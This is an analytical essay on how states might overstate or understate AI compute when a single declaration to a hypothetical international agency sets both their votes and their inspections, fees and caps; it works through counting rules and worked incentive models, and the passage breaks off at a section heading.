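# Overstating and understating compute when one declaration sets both votes and obligations

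## What a compute declaration would decide

A compute declaration is a state's formal report to an international agency on the computing hardware that counts as its own. Compute here means the machines that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly specialised chips in data centres. No agency collects such declarations from states today, but researchers have drafted agreements that would require them, and during 2026 some governments began publicly discussing an international institution for AI.

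Suppose such an agency gave each state votes in proportion to the compute it declared, and used the same figure to decide how many inspections the state receives, what it pays and how much hardware it may own or use. A government would then have a reason to declare more than it has if it wants influence, and less if it wants to be left alone. Most governments want both, and it isn't obvious in advance which motive would be stronger.

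### Why oversight proposals measure chips

Ideally a rule about dangerous AI would refer to what a model can do. But as Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, people often learn this only after developers have trained or even released the model. Regulators can know the scale of a training run beforehand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that humanity understands the dangers too poorly to ban dangerous AI as such, so a workable agreement has to rely on a proxy, namely whether anyone is using AI chips for large training runs.

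Chips are also easier to inspect than software. The largest data centres are expensive and visible, and very few firms can supply them. Belfield compares the chip supply chain with nuclear trade. Each sensitive good listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

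The relationship between compute and capability changes over time, however. In a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Belfield concedes that compute-based institutions would make much less sense if progress stopped depending on ever larger amounts of hardware. A declaration is therefore only a rough measure of what a state could do with its machines, and two states with equal declarations might differ a good deal in what they can build.

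A state's stock of chips is also different from the amount of arithmetic developers do on it, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen high-end chips of the 2025 market, running at a realistic but optimistic rate, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. An agency that knows a state's hardware can therefore estimate how large a model the state could train, and how fast, but it can't tell from the hardware alone whether anyone has done so.

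### What a state would put on the form

AI chips differ in speed, so a simple count of them would mislead. Scher and colleagues convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips that would have the same total performance. They measure performance with a score called total processing performance. To calculate it, they multiply the trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies, then double the result. An H100 scores 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840, so a chip that scores 31,680 would count as two H100-equivalents. The score leaves out memory, which also affects how useful a chip is for training, but the drafters judge that speed matters more.

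Their draft also gives the fullest account of what a declaration might contain. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would update it at least every 90 days and announce any planned transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Broken chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction, which would make it harder for a state to hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

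*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes declarations about who owns large clusters from declarations about what users do with them. Ownership information is less sensitive. In that framework, the companies that own or use the hardware make the declarations confidentially. In the arrangement discussed here, a government instead reports one total and is accountable to the agency for it.

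From here on, "declaration" means a state's formal report to the agency of the compute attributed to it. A state's true holdings are the compute that the agency's counting rules, correctly applied, would attribute to it. Overstating means declaring more than true holdings, and understating means declaring less. These definitions depend heavily on the counting rules, which have to settle, for instance, which state chips count toward when a company from one country runs them in another.

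### Where matters stand in late 2026

On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by the leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. ("Frontier" models are the most capable of their day.) The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluation. They also ask United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

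Those absences matter for any plan that rests on compute, because most frontier development happens in the United States and China. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports that, before White House talks in September, the two governments discussed a proposal to alert each other to AI incidents. That would be a much smaller step than showing each other a register of chips.

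The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (November 2026), as published by the Government of the Netherlands, commits nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies to common evaluation methods and to sharing information about incidents. It creates no agency and has no provision for states to declare their hardware. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That framework has not yet been written. The next day he told the Security Council that states must build cooperation through the UN's existing forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according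 to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The detailed designs come from researchers. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement among the NATO states and China that caps the compute anyone may use to train a model and raises the cap in steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several more and places all of them at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage", dependent on technical tools that are not yet reliable enough.

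None of these designs appears to give states votes in proportion to compute. Scher and colleagues, whose chip register is the most specific, would have a council make decisions, starting with two members, the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical staff's decisions. Members pay for the regular budget on a scale they set themselves, which need not follow chip counts. No published proposal seems to tie both votes and obligations to one compute figure, so the combination is best treated as a design under study. Finance has a closely related rule that shows how such a design can work.

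### How weighted voting works

Under weighted voting, members of an organisation hold different numbers of votes, and a motion passes when the votes in favour reach a set threshold. A state's vote share is its own votes divided by all votes. The best-known case is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) describes how each member has a quota, measured in SDRs, the fund's unit of account. Every member gets the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 SDR of its quota. The quota also determines how much money the member must provide on demand, how much it can normally borrow, and its share of any new SDRs the fund hands out. The formula that guides IMF quotas uses economic statistics, with half the weight on gross domestic product, whereas a compute agency would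 start from a figure that the state itself declared.

Influence doesn't rise evenly with votes. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, stresses that a member's share of votes generally differs from its influence on results. If three states have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a motion needs more than half to pass, any two of them can pass it, so the smallest state has as much influence as either large one. Influence can also jump at a threshold. Amendments at the IMF need 85% of the votes, which gives the United States alone an effective veto. A state just short of a blocking share would value a few extra votes far more than a state well above it.

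Large holders of compute might insist on weighted votes as a condition of joining. The research group Forethought has collected precedents in an informal note, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). In ITER, the international fusion-energy project, votes follow contributions, and the European Union has 45% while each other member has 10%. The International Seabed Authority, which states set up to head off conflict over deep-sea mining, does not have weighted votes, and Forethought tentatively suggests that this is why the United States is not a member. A state that owns a large part of the world's AI chips could likewise refuse to let a majority of states with hardly any chips decide what happens in its data centres. Smaller states worry that a few large members will outvote them on everything, and developing countries campaigned against weighted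 voting in the 1960s and 1970s. Forethought also lists lower compliance among the weaknesses of weighted voting.

About a fifth of international organisations used weighted voting in the decades after the Second World War, most often development banks and bodies that managed commodity trade. The commodity bodies had a narrow job, and exports and imports were an obvious basis for allocating votes. Compute seems a similarly convenient basis, but its suitability depends on who measures it.

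### Inspections, fees and caps

An obligation here means any burden that a declaration triggers, such as inspections, fees or caps. A single agency might impose all of them.

Inspections burden a state more by opening its facilities and putting its secrets at risk than by their expense. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, every cluster above the 16-chip line would be in a declared facility, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information. For a government that runs military work in the same buildings, that risk could easily outweigh any fee.

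Fees are simpler. The agency either charges a set rate per declared unit or divides its budget among members in proportion to their declared compute. Either way, the state can see from the schedule how much declaring one more chip would cost.

Caps are harder to reason about because different kinds create different incentives. Scher and colleagues would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, however many chips a country has declared. A state that meant to break that rule would want to hide some chips from inspectors by leaving them off the register. An agency could instead cap hardware at a fixed number of H100-equivalents, which would tempt a state near the limit to understate but wouldn't affect a state far below it. Or the agency could calculate each state's cap from a baseline, such as the state's first declaration. If the rule allows 10% growth, a state that declares 100,000 units may go up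 to 110,000, and one that declares 150,000 may go up to 165,000. This kind of cap rewards overstating while the agency is collecting baselines, just as votes do.

### One line of the form

Suppose a state that has been declaring 100,000 H100-equivalents opens a data centre with another 20,000, bringing its true holdings to 120,000. All other members together declare 900,000. For declared compute, the agency gives one vote per 1,000 units, makes one inspection visit a year per 10,000, and charges $10 a unit. An official now has to fill in the declaration for the new site.

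| Entry for the new site | Votes | Vote share | Visits a year | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0% | 10 | $1.0 million |
| 20,000 (true) | 120 | 11.8% | 12 | $1.2 million |
| 40,000 | 140 | 13.5% | 14 | $1.4 million |

A state that leaves the compute line blank avoids two inspection visits and saves $200,000 a year, but gives up nearly two percentage points of vote share. Doubling the true figure would raise its vote share by about the same amount, but inspectors would find only half the declared chips. The gain also depends on what other states declare. If every state doubled its figure, vote shares would not change and all the fees would double.

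A few more terms make it possible to compare these pressures. The net incentive is the value to the state of the votes that one more declared unit brings, minus the cost of the obligations it brings. When it is positive the state leans towards overstating, and when it is negative, towards understating. The cost of faking is what the state expects to lose, per unit, by overstating, penalties included. The cost of hiding is the same thing for understating. An accurate declaration is the state's best choice when the truth condition holds:

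−(cost of hiding) ≤ net incentive ≤ cost of faking

Suppose the official's government values the votes from one more unit at $30 and the burden of the obligations at $50, so the net incentive to declare it is −$20. The government does best to declare honestly if hiding a unit would cost it $25 in expected losses, but to leave the new data centre off the form if hiding costs only $5. If it valued the votes at $80 instead, the net incentive would be +$30, and the agency would have to watch for governments declaring chips they don't have. In practice, governments don't put dollar values on votes, and the value of a vote may change with every decision on the agenda.

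## Choosing what is counted, and as whose

Whether a declaration is accurate depends on what the agency asked for. The agency has to choose a unit of measurement and decide which state each machine belongs to before anyone can identify faked or hidden compute. It also has to settle details such as the date of the count and the smallest site that must be reported, which can change the totals considerably.

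### Chips, performance, power or use

The simplest unit is the chip, because inspectors can check a count against serial numbers without knowing what the hardware can do. But a country's share of chips can differ from its share of performance. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on data from the research group Epoch AI, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the performance. China would therefore get a larger share of the votes if they were allocated by chip count rather than by performance. Performance per chip also changes quickly. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, rose by about 65% in number between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined performance doubled.

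Under a per-chip rule, a state that wants more votes can keep old chips or buy cheap, slow ones. A state that wants fewer inspections can replace its old chips with fewer, faster ones without losing capacity. Counting data centres would be even worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but a data centre may hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips or none.

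H100-equivalents remove most of this problem by weighting each chip by its speed, but the agency still has to decide how to measure speed. AI chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares chips by their peak 8-bit rate, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses the 16-bit rate. The score in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues multiplies speed by the length of the numbers, which roughly cancels the gain from using shorter ones. A chip that matches an H100 on 16-bit numbers and has no 8-bit mode counts as one H100-equivalent under the draft treaty, but as half of one if an agency divides its 16-bit rate by the H100's 8-bit rate.

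Newer chips also handle 4-bit numbers. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that without chip exports or smuggling to China, the United States would hold between 21 and 49 times as much AI compute made in 2026 as China. The range depends on whether one rates Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips by their 8-bit or 4-bit performance. The choice of number format can therefore more than double one state's measured lead over another.

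Epoch AI points out that raw speed can also overrate a chip that moves data slowly between its memory and its processing units. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. A state with many 910Cs could cite that result to limit inspections and, if the manufacturer's specification is higher, cite the specification to gain votes. The agency could prevent this by publishing one fixed value for each chip model.

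Electrical power is harder to dispute, because meters record it. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rents had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using chip specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI rented. On those estimates, a gigawatt supported about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and about 900,000 in 2025. A rule based on power would therefore give owners of older, less efficient hardware more votes and higher fees than owners of new hardware with the same compute.

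A state could also choose where to measure. According to Epoch AI, a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it, because servers, networks and the building need electricity too. A government could therefore truthfully report 100 megawatts for a site if it counted only the chips, or about 200 if it counted the whole data centre.

The remaining option is to count the computation that a state's machines actually perform, in FLOP or in hours of chip time. This comes closest to measuring what a limit on training is meant to restrict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips do and a verifier checks it, partly by rerunning some of the declared jobs. But under such a rule a state could gain votes by running pointless calculations, or avoid fees by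 renting machines abroad for its heaviest work. The total also depends on the number format. Scher and colleagues count the operations in a training run either in 16-bit equivalents or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total. That is a sensible precaution for a cap, but if votes depended on the same total, states could gain some by switching to shorter number formats.

### Place, owner or customer

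Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre in Norway and rents it to a customer in a third country. The chips could count towards Norway, the United States or the customer's state. International law doesn't settle which, because a state may claim authority over both what happens on its territory and what its own companies do abroad.

To find out how often these claims diverge, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, listed 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States and looked up who operates each one. American companies run 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment is 56%. Chinese companies run 8% of all projects, with 5% of the investment, and the researchers think these figures understate their role.

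These figures are rough. Few projects publish chip numbers, so investment stands in for compute. The list ends in 2024 and includes planned sites, and the researchers could not identify the operators of projects worth 36% of the total. Even so, counting capacity by operator instead of location could add about half of the recorded capacity outside the United States to the American declaration. In Namibia, American and Chinese operators account for equal investment, so the two largest AI powers would each declare part of the capacity there.

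Counts by headquarters and by territory also diverge in other parts of the AI industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements and record which countries have a position in each. Switzerland has nine positions when counted by where companies are headquartered, but one when counted by where the activity takes place. Vietnam has one by headquarters and four by territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link proves that the government has control. Richardson and colleagues make the same point about data centres: a legal claim gives a state little control if the company won't cooperate and the state can't enforce it.

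Estimates of compute by country mostly count chips by where they are located. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and domestic production figures, puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which relies on a list of known clusters, gives about 75% and 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that cluster data for China are lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems. Epoch AI also estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. A government might be reluctant to declare smuggled chips even if it wanted the votes, since it would have to explain how they arrived.

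Counted by owner, the United States' share is at least as large. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and other American companies own chips too. But companies can easily rearrange ownership on paper. Epoch AI notes that a technology company may share a data centre with its developer or outside investors through a joint venture. If fees were based on ownership, a government could quietly suggest that a company transfer ownership of its chips to a foreign subsidiary before the count.

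Counting by customer would track who benefits from the machines. It would also change the totals most, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, and Chinese companies rent abroad as well. US export rules generally permit this, according to Epoch AI. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. If China's own stock is around 2 million, as Epoch's smuggling estimate implies, counting by customer might raise China's total by a third or multiply it more than fivefold.

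Export controls may lead to better records of who uses compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a US bill that would treat remote access to compute as an export. If regulators issued rules under it, cloud companies would have to verify who their buyers and end users are. Without such records, an agency would have little to check a customer-based declaration against.

### Small sites, dates and unfinished buildings

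Any reporting rule will leave out some small sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers groups of chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents if the chips are located together, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work jointly on a task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore be covered, but two would not. Scher and colleagues chose 16 mainly because a prohibited training run on so few chips would be impractically slow, but also to spare hobbyists and to set a threshold that inspectors could enforce. They think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They acknowledge that the threshold may have to drop to 8.

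A much higher threshold would save work, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers may be able to spread a large training run over several sites of, say, 5,000 chips each.

A threshold also lets states change their count by regrouping their chips. A state with 1,000 separate rooms of 16 H100s each would have 16,000 H100-equivalents but need not report any of them. It could connect the rooms with fast cables to make all 16,000 count towards its votes, or leave them apart to avoid inspections. The draft treaty forbids states to break up clusters to escape reporting, but a treaty that also awarded votes would need a rule about joining clusters.

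The date of the count matters more for AI hardware than for most things governments measure. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a stock of chips grows by about a third in 90 days, the longest gap between updates in the draft treaty. Two states with identical fleets could report totals that differ by that much if one counted at the start of the 90 days and the other at the end. New capacity has grown more slowly of late, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, but a stock growing at that rate would still gain about a quarter in 90 days. A single date for all states would remove this discrepancy, though governments could still time deliveries around it.

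The agency must also say when a chip starts to count. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running by then, and if it takes six, only about 12 million. Unless the rules specify which chips to count, a state that bought heavily in the autumn could report all the chips it had bought to gain votes, or only those already running to reduce its fees.

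Buildings under construction leave even more room to overstate compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports a July 2026 count of more than 60 very large sites, some operating and some unfinished, and compares their combined 12 million H100-equivalents with the world's deployed compute. That is fine for a news story, but in a declaration it would let a government gain votes from compute it doesn't yet have. The Federal Reserve charts planned clusters separately, and a declaration form could do the same, with no votes attached to them.

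Idle chips should probably count, because their owner can switch them on. Old chips matter less when capacity is growing quickly: if it more than triples in a year, chips over a year old make up less than a third of the total. The draft treaty counts broken chips until someone certifies their destruction. If the count also determined votes, this rule would reward a state for keeping broken chips.

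The article of the draft treaty that sets up the register makes no exception for military systems, and governments would surely ask for one. Richardson and colleagues note that some states already deliberately underreport their computing infrastructure, especially sensitive projects such as supercomputers. An exemption that covered only obligations would be the worst outcome, because military chips would then count towards a state's votes without being inspected, and governments would have a reason to classify more data centres as military. If the agency has to exempt some sites from inspection, it should also leave them out of the vote count.

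### One fleet under four rules

The choice of unit alone can change how much compute is counted. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) compares three chips with performance scores of about 12,000, 15,800 and 60,000 and rated power of 310, 700 and 1,400 watts. The middle score is that of an H100, so by performance the chips count as roughly 0.76, 1 and 3.8 H100-equivalents.

Suppose State A has 100,000 of the slowest chips. The other members together have 400,000 mid-speed chips and 100,000 of the fastest. A keeps its chips busy 90% of the time, and the others keep theirs busy 60% of the time.

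| Rule | State A | Other members | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 400,000 + 100,000 = 500,000 | 16.7% |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 × 0.76 = 76,000 | 400,000 + 380,000 = 780,000 | 8.9% |
| Rated chip power | 100,000 × 310 W = 31 MW | 280 MW + 140 MW = 420 MW | 6.9% |
| Average H100-equivalents in use | 76,000 × 0.9 = 68,400 | 780,000 × 0.6 = 468,000 | 12.8% |

A's hardware is the same in every row, but measuring by power instead of chips gives it a share well under half as large. A will therefore argue for counting chips if it mainly wants votes, and for measuring power if it mainly wants to bear a small share of the agency's budget and inspections.

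Which unit a member prefers depends on which chips it owns. If A had the 100,000 fastest chips and the other members had all the rest, A would still have 16.7% of the chips, but it would have 44% of the H100-equivalents (380,000 of 856,000). It would then want votes to depend on performance and fees to depend on the number of chips. Negotiators will know what their own countries own, so their opinions about the right technical unit deserve some suspicion.

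### Different definitions for votes and for obligations

When one rule governs both votes and obligations, State A has to accept the burdens that come with a larger share. If the treaty instead allocates votes by number of chips and fees by power, the original State A, with the slow chips, can report every number correctly and still get 16.7% of the votes while paying 6.9% of the budget.

Loose wording about whose compute is counted can also let a state declare more compute for votes than for inspections. Suppose votes depend on compute "under a state's jurisdiction" and inspections depend on compute "under a state's control". State B hosts 100,000 H100-equivalents, of which its own companies operate 40,000 and an American cloud company operates 60,000. For votes, B interprets "jurisdiction" as territory and declares 100,000. For inspections, it interprets "control" as operation by its own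 companies and declares 40,000. The United States may also claim votes for the 60,000 chips the American company operates, because it has jurisdiction over that company.

Better inspections wouldn't solve this. Making it harder or riskier to fake or hide compute has no effect on B, which is doing neither. Each of its figures rests on a defensible reading of the relevant clause, so inspectors could verify every chip in the country and find nothing to penalise.

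There is a practical reason to assign a cluster's votes and obligations to different states. Only the host state can admit inspectors, while the company that runs the machines, or that company's government, may have more say over their use. But the state that admits inspectors need not be the one whose total includes the chips. The register could list each cluster's location, owner and main customers, and name a single state that receives the votes for it, pays the fees and has the inspections counted against it.

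## Working out which way each state would misreport

Once the register lists one state for every cluster, each state's government must still decide what total to declare. The truth condition, which follows from a short calculation, predicts its choice.

The net incentive is a − b, where a is the value of the extra votes and b is the burden of the extra obligations. The burden of faking is f and the burden of hiding is h, and both depend on how likely inspectors are to notice a wrong figure.

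Imagine an official raising the declaration one unit at a time, starting from zero. Until the figure reaches true holdings, each extra unit brings a, costs b and leaves one unit fewer hidden, which saves h. The state gains a − b + h. Past true holdings, each extra unit still brings a and costs b, but now there is no chip behind it, so the state gains a − b − f. The official should stop at true holdings if no step before that point loses anything and no step after it gains anything:

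a − b + h ≥ 0 and a − b − f ≤ 0, which together give −h ≤ a − b ≤ f

At either limit the state is indifferent between the truth and a small lie, so an agency would want some margin.

### Balance without checks

If nobody checks, f and h are zero and each declared unit is worth a − b to the government, whether or not the chip exists. If a − b is positive, the government does best by declaring as much as the form allows, and if it is negative, by declaring nothing. Its true holdings don't affect this choice, so a government with 10 units and one with 60 would declare the same amount if a and b were the same for both.

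If the agency adjusts the obligations until a = b, every possible figure leaves the state equally well off. This removes the reason to lie in a particular direction, which is what James Madison hoped for from a census that set both seats and taxes, but it doesn't give the state a reason to be accurate. But the agency then needs only light checks, because even a tiny expected loss from a wrong figure, in either direction, makes the truth the best choice.

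### Why size matters

The value of one more declared unit depends on how many votes a state already has. If a state declares d and all the others together declare R, the total D is d + R and the state's vote share s is d/D. One more unit raises the share by about R/D², which is the same as:

(1 − s)/D

A state with most of the votes gains little from declaring an extra unit, because the total it enlarges is already mostly its own. At Epoch AI's estimated shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, one extra unit would raise China's vote share about three times as much as it would raise the American share (0.90 against 0.28).

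In an example agency, three members called Large, Medium and Small have true holdings of 60, 30 and 10 units. Each values one percentage point of the votes at 10. If everyone is honest, D is 100, and declaring one more unit brings Large 0.4 of a point, Medium 0.7 and Small 0.9. For all three, b is 6, f is 2 and h is 1.5, so the truth condition requires a net incentive between −1.5 and 2.

| State | True holdings | a | a − b | Best choice |
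|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60 | 4 | −2 | Understate |
| Medium | 30 | 7 | +1 | Declare truthfully |
| Small | 10 | 9 | +3 | Overstate |

The lies are limited because each extra unit moves the vote share less than the one before. If Large and Small each adjust to what the other declares, the declarations settle at about 55, 30 and 18. Small's vote share rises from 10% to about 17%, and Large's falls from 60% to about 54%. The declared total is 103, only 3% above the true one, so an agency that compared the total with chip makers' sales might not notice the misreporting.

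No flat charge b would make all three states report honestly here. Small will overstate if b is below 9 − f, and Large will understate if b is above 4 + h. A single b can prevent both only if f + h is at least 5, the spread between the highest and lowest values of a, and here f + h is 3.5. If f were 3 and h were 2, only b = 6 would work. The spread grows with the gap between the largest and smallest vote shares, so an agency whose members are very unequal needs heavier deterrence than one whose members are similar.

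A charge proportional to vote share would do better. If the only obligation is a fee, and the agency divides a fixed budget of 900 in proportion to declared compute, declaring one more unit costs Large 3.6, Medium 6.3 and Small 8.1. The net incentives shrink to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and all three states report honestly with the original f and h. This depends on members valuing votes at close to what they pay for them, and it does not reduce the burden of inspections.

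The prediction that large holders understate and small ones overstate also depends on a point of votes being worth the same to everyone, which may well be false. A country with most of the world's AI chips has the most to lose from a bad decision. If Large valued a point at 17.5 instead of 10, its a would be 7 and it would declare truthfully. A holder's size affects how far its declaration moves the votes, but predicting which way it will misreport also requires a judgment about how much its government cares about those votes.

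The calculation for Medium assumed that Large and Small were honest. If they declared 40 units between them instead of 70, Medium's a would rise to about 8.2 and it would start to overstate. If they declared 160, its a would fall to about 4.4 and it would understate. So the truth condition, worked out this way, makes honesty a state's best choice when the others are honest, but it doesn't provide the much stronger property a designer would like, that honesty is best whatever the others do. A government that expects others to cheat has to redo the calculation with its guess about how they will cheat.

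### Thresholds and steps

Under majority rule, unlike in the cases so far, many extra votes are worth nothing. With 60% of the votes, Large wins every simple-majority decision alone. It could declare 41 units instead of 60 and still have a majority, with 41 of 81 votes. Hiding those 19 units would save it 114 in obligations at an expected loss of 28.5. But if it declared only 39, it could no longer pass anything alone.

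If motions instead need two-thirds of the votes, Large can't pass one alone, but it can with either of the other states. Small could then declare 1 unit rather than 10 and have the same influence, because Large and Small together would still have 61 of 91 votes, just over two-thirds.

Medium gains nothing from declaring one extra unit, but it would gain a veto by declaring 36 units instead of 30. Large and Small together would then have 70 of 106 votes, about 66%, and could no longer pass a motion without it. The six fake units cost Medium 6 × (6 + 2) = 48, so it will overstate if it values a veto at more than that. Small would then lose all its influence, since Large and Medium could pass anything between them and nothing could pass without both. A designer who looked only at single units would miss this and expect Medium to understate. When extra votes matter only at certain thresholds,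 the designer has to compare the value of reaching each threshold with the total cost of getting there.

Obligations can also jump at a threshold. Suppose a state that declares 50 units must accept permanent inspectors, which costs it 100. Large would then have a strong reason to declare 49, while Medium and Small wouldn't be affected. An agency can at least check for this kind of misreporting by looking for an unlikely number of states just below the threshold.

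### Two kinds of cap

In January 2025, the United States drew up an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, that would have put a fixed cap on the number of advanced chips a middle tier of countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could import. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), each country's limit for 2025 to 2027 was a total processing performance of 790 million, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 didn't count, so a country near its limit would have gained from buying them, as well as from any chip that the count missed.

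In the three-state example, suppose the right to run one more unit is worth 3 to each state, and the agency forbids any state to run more than 50 units. If Large declared honestly, it would have to switch off 10 units. For each of those units, its net incentive to declare falls from −2 to −5, so h would have to be at least 5 to keep Large honest. Medium and Small are well under the cap and have no new reason to lie.

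If the agency instead sets each cap at 110% of the state's baseline, each extra unit in the first declaration lets the state run 1.1 more units later, which is worth 3.3. The net incentive rises from −2 to 1.3 for Large, from 1 to 4.3 for Medium, and from 3 to 6.3 for Small. Large, which used to understate, now tells the truth, and Medium joins Small in overstating. A cap at 90% of baseline also rewards overstating, because a higher baseline still gives a higher cap. The effect disappears only for states that don't expect to reach their cap.

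Timing makes this worse because each state's cap is fixed once the agency has set the baselines. A state approaching its cap then has a reason to understate its compute, as it would under any fixed cap. The same government could therefore overstate its compute in the first year and hide chips in the fifth.

Permission to use hardware can also help the agency. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a country keep using its AI chips as long as supervision can verify that the use is safe, which the drafters describe as a positive incentive to join. If a state can lawfully run only the chips it has declared, declaring a chip brings a benefit as well as a burden. This lowers b, especially for chips that are hard to use in secret.

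### Secrecy and prestige

An average b can mislead because the burden differs between sites. Suppose Large has 55 ordinary units with a burden of 4 each and 5 units in a military laboratory with a burden of 40 each. The average is 7, which with a = 4 wrongly suggests that the state would want to hide everything. Its net incentive is zero for the ordinary units, which it would declare, and −36 for each military unit, which it would leave out unless the drawbacks of hiding them were enormous. Understating of this kind produces a declaration that is accurate except for the omitted units.

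Prestige pushes the other way, and it can matter even when a declaration brings no votes. The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is a reasonable test because operators choose whether to enter. China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, after the United States had put its Wuxi supercomputing centre and the manufacturer Sugon on a trade blacklist, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the ranking, has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit, and that the aim was to avoid American attention. A scientist quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* also blamed the worsening relationship with the United States. Two of the missing machines still appeared in papers written for a supercomputing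 prize.

Then in June 2026 China entered LineShine, a machine that took first place. Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, said in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) that he was surprised not by its speed but by China's decision to submit it and seek recognition. The change fits the model fairly well. LineShine uses only Chinese chips and reportedly had no public funding, so, as Tom's Hardware points out, Washington had less to cut off in response. Disclosure had become less risky, and China had a machine to show off. A government's tendency to overstate or understate can evidently reverse within a few years, so an agency that had classed China as a habitual understater in 2025 would have needed to reassess it.

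A government that wants prestige will also choose a flattering measurement. LineShine won on a test of high-precision arithmetic but came fourth on one closer to AI training, with 7.92 exaflops against 16.7 for the American machine El Capitan. (An exaflop here is a billion billion operations a second.) For the test it won, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives a measured speed of 2.198 exaflops and a theoretical peak of 2.736. Someone filling in a form for LineShine could truthfully give the peak, which is about a quarter higher than the measured speed.

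### When companies know more than their government

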